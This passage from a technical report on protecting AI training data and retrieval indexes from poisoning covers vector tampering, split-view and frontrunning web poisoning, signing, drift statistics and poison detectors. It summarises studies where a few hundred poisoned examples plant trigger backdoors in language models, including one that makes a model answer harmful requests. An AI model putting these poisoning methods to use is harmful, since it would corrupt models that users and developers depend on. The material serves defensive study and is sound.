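| Embedding model version | Questions and chunks get embeddings from different models, so the search returns the wrong policy |
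| Chunk text | Someone edits an entry directly in the database |
| Chunk vector | Someone alters the embedding of an old policy so that it comes up for every refund question |

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) observes that developers routinely verify model weights but protect prompt templates and configuration files only weakly. Retrieval indexes have a similar gap. According to *VectorSmuggle* (2026), the major vector databases don't appear to have built-in ways to verify where a stored embedding came from or keep a tamper-evident record of later changes.

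A team can add these controls itself by storing a hash of the text, a hash of the vector and the exact version of the embedding model with each index entry. Separate hashes show which part changed. The team should also sign each entry's hashes together with its identifier, because otherwise an attacker could swap the vectors of two chunks and both vector hashes would still appear on the approved list.

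### Vectors that do not match their text

A matching hash doesn't show that a vector was correct when it was hashed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, study this problem in small offline devices that receive text and precomputed vectors in signed update packages. Publishers include the vectors because computing them on the device is slow. Computing vectors for 950 passages took about 29 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. An insider at the publisher could pair harmless text with vectors that make it come up for questions the insider chooses. A reviewer reading the text would find nothing wrong, and the signature would be valid.

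To find the mismatch, the team re-embeds a random sample of stored chunks with the recorded version of the embedding model and compares each result with the stored vector. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A stored vector that was computed from the chunk's text scores very close to 1, while one computed from unrelated text scores much lower.

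If 1% of the refund assistant's 200,000 vectors are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If an attacker altered only 20 vectors, the chance falls to about 3%. A sample is therefore enough to find a widespread fault, such as a job that used the wrong model, but a team that fears a targeted attack has to re-embed everything.

Recomputed vectors rarely match the originals exactly, because computers round intermediate results and the order of additions varies with hardware and workload. The check must therefore allow some tolerance, which an attacker can exploit. For a question q, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis define the margin m(q) as the angle from the question to the nearest wrong chunk minus the angle from the question to the right one. If the check accepts any vector whose cosine with the honest one is at least τ, an attacker can rotate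 the wrong chunk's vector towards the question by arccos τ. The wrong chunk then ranks first whenever m(q) < arccos τ. A team can use a query log to calculate the share of its questions that meet this condition, without running an attack.

In five test collections, the margins were small. With a tolerance no larger than rounding error, an attacker could hijack up to 5.5% of questions, or up to 1.2% with exact duplicates excluded. A tolerance wide enough to allow for the difference between the full-precision and 8-bit versions of a small embedding model left 98–100% of questions open to attack. On the Raspberry Pi, an attack within that tolerance cut the share of correct answers from 75% to 39%. The percentages of questions open to attack overstate what one altered index could do, because they assume the attacker alters the index separately for each question and count only questions for which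 the right chunk originally came first.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose comparing the compressed codes in which many databases store vectors. Each code covers a range of values, so small rounding differences seldom change it. The checker computes its own codes from the text, accepts a neighbouring code only where its own value lies near a boundary, and then replaces the stored codes with its own. The method accepted every unaltered vector in their samples on three kinds of computer. It also blocked an attack on an index of 57,638 documents. The altered vectors in that attack had passed the tolerance check and put the attacker's document first for 25% of the targeted questions. A company with ordinary servers can take the simpler approach of discarding the supplied vectors and computing its own from the approved text.

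### Links that change and snapshots that don't

A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks on web datasets, one that changes data before that point and one that changes it afterward.

Publishers of large image datasets often release only web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users later download the images from whoever controls each address at that time. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images, an attack called split-view poisoning. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets and estimated that controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60.

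To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some expired domains and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a test on a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the resulting model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

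If the publisher includes a hash of each image, computed when the list was made, the downloader can discard every image that no longer matches. This stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards images that websites have merely resized or re-encoded. The Conceptual Captions 3M dataset listed 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million still matched the originals, so a hash check would have discarded 62% of the available images. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match it.

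Before Carlini and colleagues' study, two of the ten datasets came with image hashes, but most download scripts ignored them. One version of LAION-5B had hashes of the web address and caption, which couldn't reveal a changed image. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no image hashes.

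A retrieval index has the same weakness if the team approves a list of web pages and a crawler fetches them again every week. Checking each page against a hash of its approved version would block changes made by a hijacker, but it would also block every legitimate update until somebody reviewed it.

Frontrunning poisoning, the other attack, happens before there is anything to hash. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its English articles twice a month. The program copies them in a predictable order, so an attacker can usually estimate to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article, and make a false edit just before then. Even if an editor removes the edit an hour later, the published copy still contains it. The hash is computed from that copy, so anyone who downloads the poisoned text will find that it matches.

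Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They used cautious assumptions about timing, but they ignored account bans and limits on rapid editing, and they don't expect anyone to reach that figure in practice.

The defence is to make the attacker keep the false text in place for longer. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each copy back and apply later corrections from trusted editors. The researchers estimated that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper doesn't report that Wikipedia adopted either change. A company that crawls a public support forum at the same hour every Sunday can likewise vary the hour and index only posts that are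 several days old.

### From a proposal to common practice

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, Microsoft, 2021) proposes combining hashing with provenance. In this design, every dataset, model and piece of training software has a signed manifest, and a fine-tuned model's manifest also points to the manifests of its base model and training data. The training program verifies everything before training starts. A public ledger records the order of publication, because a signer's computer clock may be wrong.

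Verifying data during training is harder. Training programs read data in small batches, and engineers often try several batch sizes. Checking each batch as it arrives therefore requires a separate set of hashes for each batch size they might use.

Stokes and colleagues prefer this approach to statistical detection of poison, which produces false alarms and misses some attacks. But they report no poisoning experiment, and their paper's title overstates what the design can do. The design can stop changes made to a dataset after its creator signs it, but poisoned examples written and signed by a vendor would pass every check.

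Signing has since become more common for models. In April 2025, Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a model-signing library through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Google described signing datasets as a future goal. That June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a format in which one signature covers a list of file hashes. These files can include model weights, configuration, tokenizers (which divide text into tokens) and datasets. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

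Practice for datasets is less settled. Speakers at SciPy 2025, a scientific computing conference, proposed extending OpenSSF signing to datasets and said that the field still lacked a standard way to verify where models come from. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF that signing a model's files doesn't cover the provenance of its training data. Stokes and colleagues had hoped that C2PA, a coalition that sets provenance standards for media files, would extend its work to machine learning. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* now explains how to use its signed manifests for datasets and models. For example, the manifest of an unpacked dataset can list the compressed file it came from.

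### The joint guidance

NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners released their guidance in May 2025. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

The agencies ask organisations to hash data in storage and in transit, and to sign each dataset when they take it in. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, using methods expected to withstand future quantum computers. Organisations should store each lasting change as a new entry in a signed, append-only database and verify the database's certificate at every training run. If that check fails, they should stop training and audit the whole database. The agencies also recommend asking data and model suppliers to formally certify that their products contain no known compromised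 data.

An append-only database makes deletion difficult, and the agencies acknowledge that organisations may need to remove old material. One solution is to keep only hashes in the permanent log and store the data elsewhere. The company can then delete a customer's support ticket without breaking the log. It should add a random value to each ticket before hashing it, and delete that value along with the ticket. Otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short ticket and confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the log.

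The guidance contains no experiments of its own. Its figures for poisoning web datasets, including the $60 attack and the 6.5% of Wikipedia, match those of Carlini and colleagues, but it omits their warning that bans and editing limits would probably keep an attacker below 6.5%. The case for hashes and signatures rests mainly on well-established cryptography. The agencies give no data on how often these controls have prevented poisoning or what they cost to run. They call filtering out malicious content "a best-effort endeavor" and say they can't yet prescribe precise methods for it.

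### What the approval rests on

If the approved training set already contains the 60-day answers, an integrity check will pass every day until somebody corrects them, and then it will raise an alarm.

A malicious release can carry a valid signed record of its origin. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files with such records under the name of TanStack, an open-source software project. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind a framework for these records, the attackers proposed a code change, which a misconfigured automatic check ran with TanStack's own permissions. Their code planted files in a cache that the release process later reused. During the release, the planted code copied a temporary signing credential from memory and used it to publish the packages. The records named the right repository and release process because the attack took place inside that process.

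SLSA argues that stricter isolation between build jobs would have blocked the attack. It adds that both jobs that published malicious packages ended with a "failure" status, so an alert for packages published by failed jobs could have caught the problem within minutes. In June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's compromised account to publish at least 32 more malicious packages with valid provenance, according to the security research group Unit 42. These incidents involved software, but a dataset's signature would be just as misleading if someone tampered with the data before the release process signed it.

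The approval therefore needs its own record, with the hash of the approved version, the approver's name, and a description of what they examined. In the refund assistant's case, a reviewer might sign the full set of 50,000 training examples after reading 200 chosen at random. She would have about a 5% chance of seeing any of the 12 wrong answers in batch 7.

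## Comparing new data with a known-good baseline

A reviewer who reads 200 of 50,000 examples will miss most small faults. If the company has an earlier version of the data that it used without trouble, she can narrow the search by starting with whatever has changed.

### What counts as a baseline

A known-good baseline is a fixed version of a dataset, index or model that someone has examined, found to behave acceptably and kept for comparison. It needs a version number or hash, because otherwise nobody can show that its contents are still the same. A live index that changes whenever the crawler runs can't serve as a baseline. Neither can last month's training set if nobody examined and approved it, even if nobody complained about it. For a dataset, the approval record should also identify the model trained on it, the training settings and the test results, because the dataset's effects only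 appear in a trained model.

A baseline is known to be good only for what the team tested. Suppose version 3 of the refund assistant's training set produced a model that answered every refund question correctly, but nobody asked it about water damage. Version 3 is a known-good baseline only for refunds. If it contains the forum volunteer's mistaken warranty claim, comparing new data with version 3 won't flag that claim.

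Teams sometimes also use "baseline" to mean a reference set of test questions or a set of planted check items. With a reference set, the team puts the questions to the model and compares its replies with answers that an employee has checked against current policy. Planted check items are faulty records that the team deliberately adds to incoming data to test whether its checks find them. If the team plants 20 wrong refund answers and reviewers find 15, the reviewers catch about three-quarters of such errors. The team must remove all 20 before training so that they don't poison the model.

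The test questions should not come from the data under test. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Meta, where programs retrain recommendation models every few hours or days on the latest records and hold back a few for testing. If a logging program breaks, it probably corrupts both the training and held-back records, so the new model passes its test and then performs badly in use.

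### Gates in order

A validation gate is an automatic test that data must pass before a team trains on it or adds it to an index. Two systems for tabular data shaped current practice. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google, 2019) argued that input errors can cancel out any gain from a faster or more accurate algorithm, so data deserves as much care as the algorithm. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues at Amazon, 2018) described the system now known as Deequ. Its users write "unit tests" for data, modelled on the short programs software engineers use to check that a piece of code works.

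Schema and range rules come first because they take little compute and need only one record at a time. For a fine-tuning example, the rules might require a request, a non-empty answer, a valid date and a source label from an approved list. These rules test only form. Schelter and colleagues distinguish syntactic from semantic accuracy. For example, "blue" is a valid entry in a colour column even if the product is red. Similarly, "60 days" is a valid refund period even if the actual policy is different.

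The next gate counts the records from each source. It would catch a vendor batch that stopped at 1,900 rows, or a source that fell to zero, as long as an earlier version or a written plan gives the expected number. Amazon's system can also calculate the normal range from earlier batches. In one example, it issues a warning if a new batch's size is more than three standard deviations from the earlier mean, and an error if it is more than four. If the refund company imports 1,000 support tickets in a typical week, with a standard deviation of 50, a week with 840 tickets produces a warning and a week with 790 stops the import.

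The gate has to measure new records separately from the full dataset. If 100 of the 2,000 answers in a new batch are empty, 5% of the batch is faulty, but those answers make up only 0.2% of a 50,000-example set. Amazon's system calculates both figures and stores running totals so it doesn't have to reread the old data.

Duplicate checks come before distribution tests because repeated records distort every share and average. If an export job runs twice, it doubles the weight of its source. If a crawler gets a login page at 400 addresses, it fills the index with 400 copies of the same useless chunk. Deequ measures duplication with distinctness, which is the number of different values divided by the number of rows, and uniqueness, which is the share of those values that occur exactly once. In a set of ten answers where one appears three times and the rest appear once, distinctness is 8/10 and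 uniqueness is 7/8. Neither measure catches near-duplicates, which NSA recommends finding with fuzzy matching or clustering. The same gate should remove any training example that matches a reference question.

Distribution tests come last. They compare the overall make-up of the new data with that of the baseline, so they can detect changes even when every individual record follows the rules.

### Measuring a shift in the mix

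Suppose that 60% of the chunks in the refund assistant's index come from manuals and policies, 30% from help pages and 10% from support tickets. After a rebuild, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The population stability index (PSI) turns this change into one number. Banks use it to check whether their current customers still resemble the people on whom they built a credit model. If qᵢ is a group's share in the baseline and pᵢ is its share in the new data, then

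PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

- Manuals and policies contribute (0.50 − 0.60) · ln(0.50 / 0.60) = 0.018.
- Help pages contribute nothing, because their share stayed the same.
- Support tickets contribute (0.20 − 0.10) · ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.069.

The total is about 0.09. The shares of manuals and tickets each changed by ten percentage points, but tickets contribute nearly four times as much because their share doubled.

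Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, give the usual rule of thumb: a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and above 0.25 a significant change that requires action. By this rule, the retrieval index has changed little, although the share of customer-written text in it has doubled. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* uses a different cut-off, describing two distributions as severely different at 0.2.

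Yurdakul and Naranjo object that people use these cut-offs without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes. Both rates depend on sample size. If nothing has changed, PSI multiplied by the number of sampled records approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are groups. With three groups, 5% of unchanged samples will have a PSI above 5.99 divided by the sample size. For 60 records, that threshold is 0.10, so the usual cut-off gives a false alarm about one time in twenty. For 50,000 records, it is 0.00012, and a shift of 0.4 percentage points between two sources would be statistically significant. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) concludes that fixed cut-offs are hard to justify statistically and that significance tests are of doubtful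 use with very large samples.

The choice of groups matters just as much. If the company counts manuals, policies and tickets together as "support material", the shares are 70% and 30% both before and after the rebuild, so the PSI is zero. If a group is empty in one version, the PSI can't be calculated, because the formula divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence for such cases. It compares each version with the average of the two, so it still works when one version has an empty group. Its scale is different, and the rebuilt index scores about 0.01 on it, so a team can't reuse the PSI cut-offs.

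Thresholds are therefore conventions. A team can set a more useful one by calculating the PSI between pairs of past versions it accepted, then investigating any new version whose PSI is well above the range of those values. It may also want a separate, stricter limit for sources that outsiders can write to, such as support tickets.

### Comparing what the text says

Every chunk has a source label but no label for its topic or writing style. One way to compare these properties across versions is to use embeddings. A program embeds both versions with the same model, averages the vectors in each, and measures the distance between the averages. To judge whether that distance is large, it pools the two versions, splits the pool at random into two sets of the original sizes, and measures again, repeating this many times. If only 1% of the random splits produce a distance at least as large as the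 real one, chance is a poor explanation. Small groups of chunks have little effect on the averages, though. If 0.5% of a new version is planted text and the rest is unchanged, the average moves by only 0.5% of the distance between the old average and the planted text's average.

Topic shares are easier to interpret. The program sorts the baseline's embeddings into clusters, assigns each new text to the nearest cluster, and calculates the population stability index (PSI) between the baseline's cluster shares and the new data's. The clusters have to stay fixed, because if the program forms new ones for each version, cluster 12 may be about refunds in March and dishwashers in April.

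A topic test may show that refund examples rose from 5% to 8% but not what is different about them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes such differences using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of numbers. Most of the numbers are zero, and each tends to stand for one concept, such as mentions of dogs. The researchers ran texts through a language model and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled concepts appeared in each text. They then subtracted each concept's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other and used the concepts with the largest gaps as the description.

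Another language model graded the top five concepts for two collections with known differences. One collection held film descriptions from different genres, and the other held answers written in different tones. The model gave 1 for a match with the known difference, 0.5 for a related concept and 0 for an unrelated one. The average scores were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Directly asking a language model to find the differences cost two to eight times as much.

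Jiang and colleagues also looked for pairs of concepts that occur together more often than chance would predict. Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

ln[p(i,j) / (p(i) · p(j))] / −ln p(i,j)

where p(i) and p(j) are the shares of texts that contain each concept and p(i,j) is the share that contain both. It equals 0 if the concepts are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. If ten texts in 1,000 are in Croatian, and those ten alone are full of emojis, the pair scores 1, although each concept appears in just 1% of the texts. The researchers added ten texts with odd combinations of this sort to 990 ordinary ones, and their method recovered the combinations. A language model asked to find correlations in the same texts succeeded or failed depending on the order in which it received them. They also found an unplanned pattern in the data used to train Tulu 3,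 an openly documented model: maths questions in a particular format led the model to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers.

The autoencoder's concept list has about 4,000 gaps. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the gaps exist because Goodfire, which supplied the autoencoder, removed many harmful features. A gate that relies on this list could therefore miss the kind of content a safety team most wants to find.

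*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a later paper, weakens the case for the more elaborate method by finding that a simpler one is competitive. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each prompt. A program groups similar differences, and each group becomes one general statement, such as "model A is more wordy". The program drops any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.

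Examples in two versions of a training set don't usually come in matching pairs, so this procedure doesn't carry over directly. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) uses a method that needs no pairs, although its data consists of images. One model proposes differences based on a small sample from each dataset, and a second step scores each proposal against the full datasets. The scoring step can't find differences that the first model didn't propose. If the sample contained 100 of the 2,000 examples in vendor batch 7, it would have about a 46% chance of including any of the 12 wrong refund answers. Even then, it would probably include only one or two, too few to stand out as a difference between datasets.

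### Alerts that engineers ignore

If a gate raises too many false alarms, people stop reading its alerts. Engineers at Meta originally received an alert whenever the share of filled-in values in a data field fell by more than 30%. So many of these alerts were false that the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. Shankar and colleagues point out that blocking too much new data leaves an old model in service, while blocking too little lets broken models through.

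Comparing new data with a baseline can raise false alarms for two reasons. First, many fields record nearly the same thing, such as whether a user watched a video for one, two or five seconds, so one broken program triggers many alerts. Second, comparing each day only with the day before makes every Monday look abnormal because it differs from Sunday.

Their replacement, GATE, summarises each day's data with six statistics per field, including the share of filled-in values, the mean, and the distance between that day's distribution and the previous day's. It converts these statistics to a common scale, averages them over groups of related fields, and compares the day with the most similar earlier days on which nothing went wrong. It alerts engineers if even those days are very different from the new one.

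The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month and more than 20,000 fields. Precision, the share of alerts that matched a real drop in performance, averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier published method when both had to catch 90% of the drops. The gain was larger where failures were rare (2.9 times) than where they were common (1.3 times). Both datasets were tables of user activity from a single summer, so the figures can't be applied to text. But the two causes of false alarms probably occur with text as well. A change in formatting can alter average length, vocabulary and embeddings at once, and support tickets can vary by season.

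### How much a reviewer has to read

Automatic gates miss some faults, which people then have to find. If a share p of a large dataset is bad and a reviewer reads n randomly chosen examples, the chance that she sees at least one bad example is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, she has to read n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) examples.

| Share of bad examples | Examples to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
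|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 0.00016% | about 1.9 million |

The last row describes a case such as 250 planted documents in a collection of about 156 million, where finding them by reading documents at random is impractical.

The table assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad example she reads. If she recognises only half of them, she needs to read about 1,200 examples instead of 598. NSA warns that some subtle edits look valid to human reviewers but still affect a model, and reading more examples will not catch those. A wrong refund period is easier to spot if the reviewer has the current policy in front of her.

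A dataset can contain bad examples even when a sample from it looks clean. If 250 of the 50,000 training examples are bad, a reviewer who reads a random sample of 598 will miss all 250 about 5% of the time.

The 12 wrong answers in batch 7 are even harder to find. She would have to read about 11,000 of the 50,000 examples for a 95% chance of seeing one. If she had a reason to suspect batch 7, she could get the same chance by reading about 440 of its 2,000 examples. Without a reason, dividing the set into batches doesn't reduce the reading, because 440 examples from each of 25 batches is still 11,000. A baseline comparison is useful mainly because it can give her that reason. If version 4 differs from version 3 only in batch 7 and a few hundred staff examples, she can limit her reading to those.

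### Gradual and abrupt changes

NSA's guidance gives a rule of thumb for judging what caused a change found in a comparison. Gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. The rule assumes that attackers often want to alter a model's performance quickly and by a large amount, so an attacker who makes changes gradually can avoid suspicion.

Suppose someone files enough fake support tickets to raise tickets' share of the refund index by one percentage point a month, from 10% to 20%, while the share of manuals and policies falls from 60% to 50%. The PSI between one month and the next never exceeds about 0.001, but measured against the original version it reaches 0.09 after ten months. A team that compares each version only with the previous one would see ten negligible changes, so it needs a fixed baseline as well as a recent one. The fixed comparison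 would still show only that tickets had become more common, which also happens when a company sells more appliances.

Changes with no malicious cause are often sudden. Shankar and colleagues cite shopping days such as Black Friday, and they report that engineering bugs almost always corrupt some fields in Meta's data. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that enters the market and checks everybody's credit file. Each customer suddenly has one more enquiry on record, and a credit model may rate them all as riskier although nothing about them has changed.

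The likelihood that an abrupt change is an attack depends on how common attacks and abrupt changes are. If the refund team sees 20 abrupt changes a year and suffers one attack every five years, then 99 out of 100 abrupt changes have an innocent cause, even if every attack is abrupt. The rule can still be true in the weak sense that an abrupt change is more suspicious than a gradual one, but it doesn't mean that an abrupt change is probably an attack.

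Some attacks change neither the source counts nor the topic shares. For example, an attacker at the vendor could replace 250 ordinary refund answers with 250 that contain a backdoor but cover the same topics at similar lengths. Finding them requires detectors that check individual records for signs of deliberate poisoning.

The speed of a change is a reasonable guide to urgency, since a sudden shift can do more damage before anyone reacts. To find the cause, the team has to look up which source changed and who changed it.

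### When the baseline is wrong

The baseline may already be poisoned, and a comparison, like an integrity check, passes any fault that was in the approved version. Automatically generated rules have the same weakness. Amazon's system can examine existing data and suggest constraints, such as a list of permitted values, but a list drawn from faulty data will permit the faults. Schelter and colleagues leave it to the user to check each suggestion for a similar reason, since a rule that fits today's data may not fit future data.

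Keeping several old baselines helps if the poison arrived after the earliest one, because comparing the current data with that version will show the planted records among the differences. If the poison was there from the start, the team needs evidence from outside the dataset. Reference answers that an employee wrote directly from the refund policy would expose the 60-day error, but not a backdoor, because ordinary questions don't include the trigger.

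Independent sources can also provide outside evidence. The NSA suggests that developers who use web data might trust an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. The refund company could ask two vendors to answer the same questions and examine where they disagree, but this fails if both vendors copied from the same public dataset.

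These measures don't prove that a baseline is clean, so the objection is partly right. But the company has to examine the baseline thoroughly only once, and reviewers can then concentrate on how later releases differ from it. Without a baseline, they would have to repeat the full examination for every release.

An outdated baseline is a more common problem. When the company changed its refund period from 60 days to 30, every corrected answer differed from the approved data. A team that treats the old version as permanently right will block the correction and keep serving the stale answer. But if each version that passes the gates automatically becomes the next baseline, the fake-ticket attacker could shift the baseline by one percentage point a month. A person should therefore approve each new baseline and record the reason, in this case the new refund policy and the date it took effect.

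## Finding poisoned examples in fine-tuning data

A baseline comparison would miss the 250 backdoored refund answers from the attacker at the vendor, so the team needs detectors that examine individual examples. How good these detectors must be depends on how few poisoned examples can do harm.

### How much poison is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, which is how researchers used to measure these attacks. The team, which included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model got about 20 training tokens per weight, so the largest got more than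 20 times as much text as the smallest.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. Each document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's.

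Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the refund team's situation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In one of those tests, the trigger made the model answer in German. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

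Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to the Llama results:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. When n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, its logarithm grows by a factor of 5/3. To keep the success rate the same, 0.86^β has to shrink by that factor, which takes ln(5/3) / −ln 0.86, or between three and four, extra poisoned examples. The researchers warn that slightly different results could have produced a different equation, so it is best read as a summary of this experiment.

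Training settings mattered more than dataset size. In a set of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 20 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor at the highest learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and 90 at the lowest. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor.

Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more data, and that they didn't establish whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training a commercial model receives afterwards. In a small test, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, so a developer would have to know about the backdoor to write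 them. The 250 examples in the vendor attack are several times the number that worked in these fine-tuning tests.

### What the detectors rely on

The simplest detector compares word frequencies with those in a reference set. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, a study of poison that is unusually hard to filter, use this version:

ratio(w) = f_new(w) / (f_ref(w) + 1/N)

For each word w, f is its share of all the words in a set, and N is the number of words in the reference set. The added 1/N prevents division by zero. Suppose the new set and the reference set each contain 5 million words, and a made-up trigger word occurs 250 times in the new set and never in the reference set. Its ratio is 250. A word that is equally common in both sets, such as "refund", has a ratio of about 1. The detector flags every example containing a word whose ratio exceeds a threshold, so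 it catches poison only if the poison contains words that are rare in the reference set. It would miss a trigger such as "thanks in advance", which is made of common words.

A team can also use a language model as a judge. In Draganov and colleagues' version, the judge first reads up to 1,000 examples and describes what an attacker might be trying to do, then checks every example against that description. This works only if a reader can recognise the poison from the text. The first stage also needs enough poisoned examples in the sample, and if 250 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 contains about five.

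Activation clustering and outlier tests work with numerical representations of the examples, either embeddings or a model's internal activations. Activation clustering divides the examples into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspect. It assumes that poisoned examples resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Isolation forest, a common outlier test, repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to isolate each example. Unusual examples take fewer splits, so the test finds poison that is both rare and unusual.

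The spectral signatures method finds the direction v in which the examples' representations vary most. It then scores each example xᵢ by its squared distance from the average x̄ along that direction:

sᵢ = ((xᵢ − x̄) · v)²

If a share p of the set is poisoned, and the average poisoned example lies at distance d from the average clean one, the gap between them adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. The method works only if this amount is large compared with the ordinary variation among clean examples. It is about 0.005d² when 0.5% of the set is poisoned, and zero when the whole set is poisoned, because there are no clean examples. A related method, SPECTRE, first rescales the data to even out the ordinary variation, so that a small gap stands out more.

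Paraphrasing requires no detection. A second model rewrites every answer, which helps if the harm lies in the exact wording rather than the meaning. Rewriting would remove a strange phrase from an answer but would keep a false refund period of 60 days. A trigger in the requests also survives if the team rewrites only the answers.

Most of these assumptions fail when poisoned examples read like ordinary training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three text anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. The detectors were set to flag 2% of the total. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, while flagging 2% at random would have caught about two.

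### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if poison is rare. Suppose that the refund team has a detector that catches 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The probability that a flagged example is poisoned is

t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

where t is the share of poisoned examples that the detector catches, f is its false positive rate, and p is the share of the set that is poisoned. For 250 poisoned examples in 50,000, p is 0.005.

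| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 225 | 25 |
| Harmless | 2,488 | 47,262 |

Of the 2,713 flagged examples, 225 (about 8%) are poisoned. The false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45% for half of the flagged examples to be poisoned.

A second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, but two detectors that both react to odd wording will tend to make the same mistakes. If the mistakes were unrelated and the second detector had the same error rates and checked only the examples flagged by the first, about 62% of those it flagged again would be poisoned. The two together would still miss nearly 50 of the 250 poisoned examples.

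The team could instead discard everything that the first detector flags. Losing 5% of the good examples may not matter much, unless they include most of the examples about some unusual product. The 25 poisoned examples that the detector missed are a bigger worry because, by the equation for Llama, they would still give the attacker a success rate of about 67% in the remaining 47,000 or so examples. To lower that rate to about 8%, the detector would have to catch 96% of the poisoned examples, leaving ten. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more than 25 poisoned examples in the German test, so for some models 25 might do no harm.

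### Phantom Transfer

The 90% detection rate is an assumption, and for some kinds of poison it is far too high. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that doesn't mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. When the teacher and the student came from different model families, the effect nearly disappeared.

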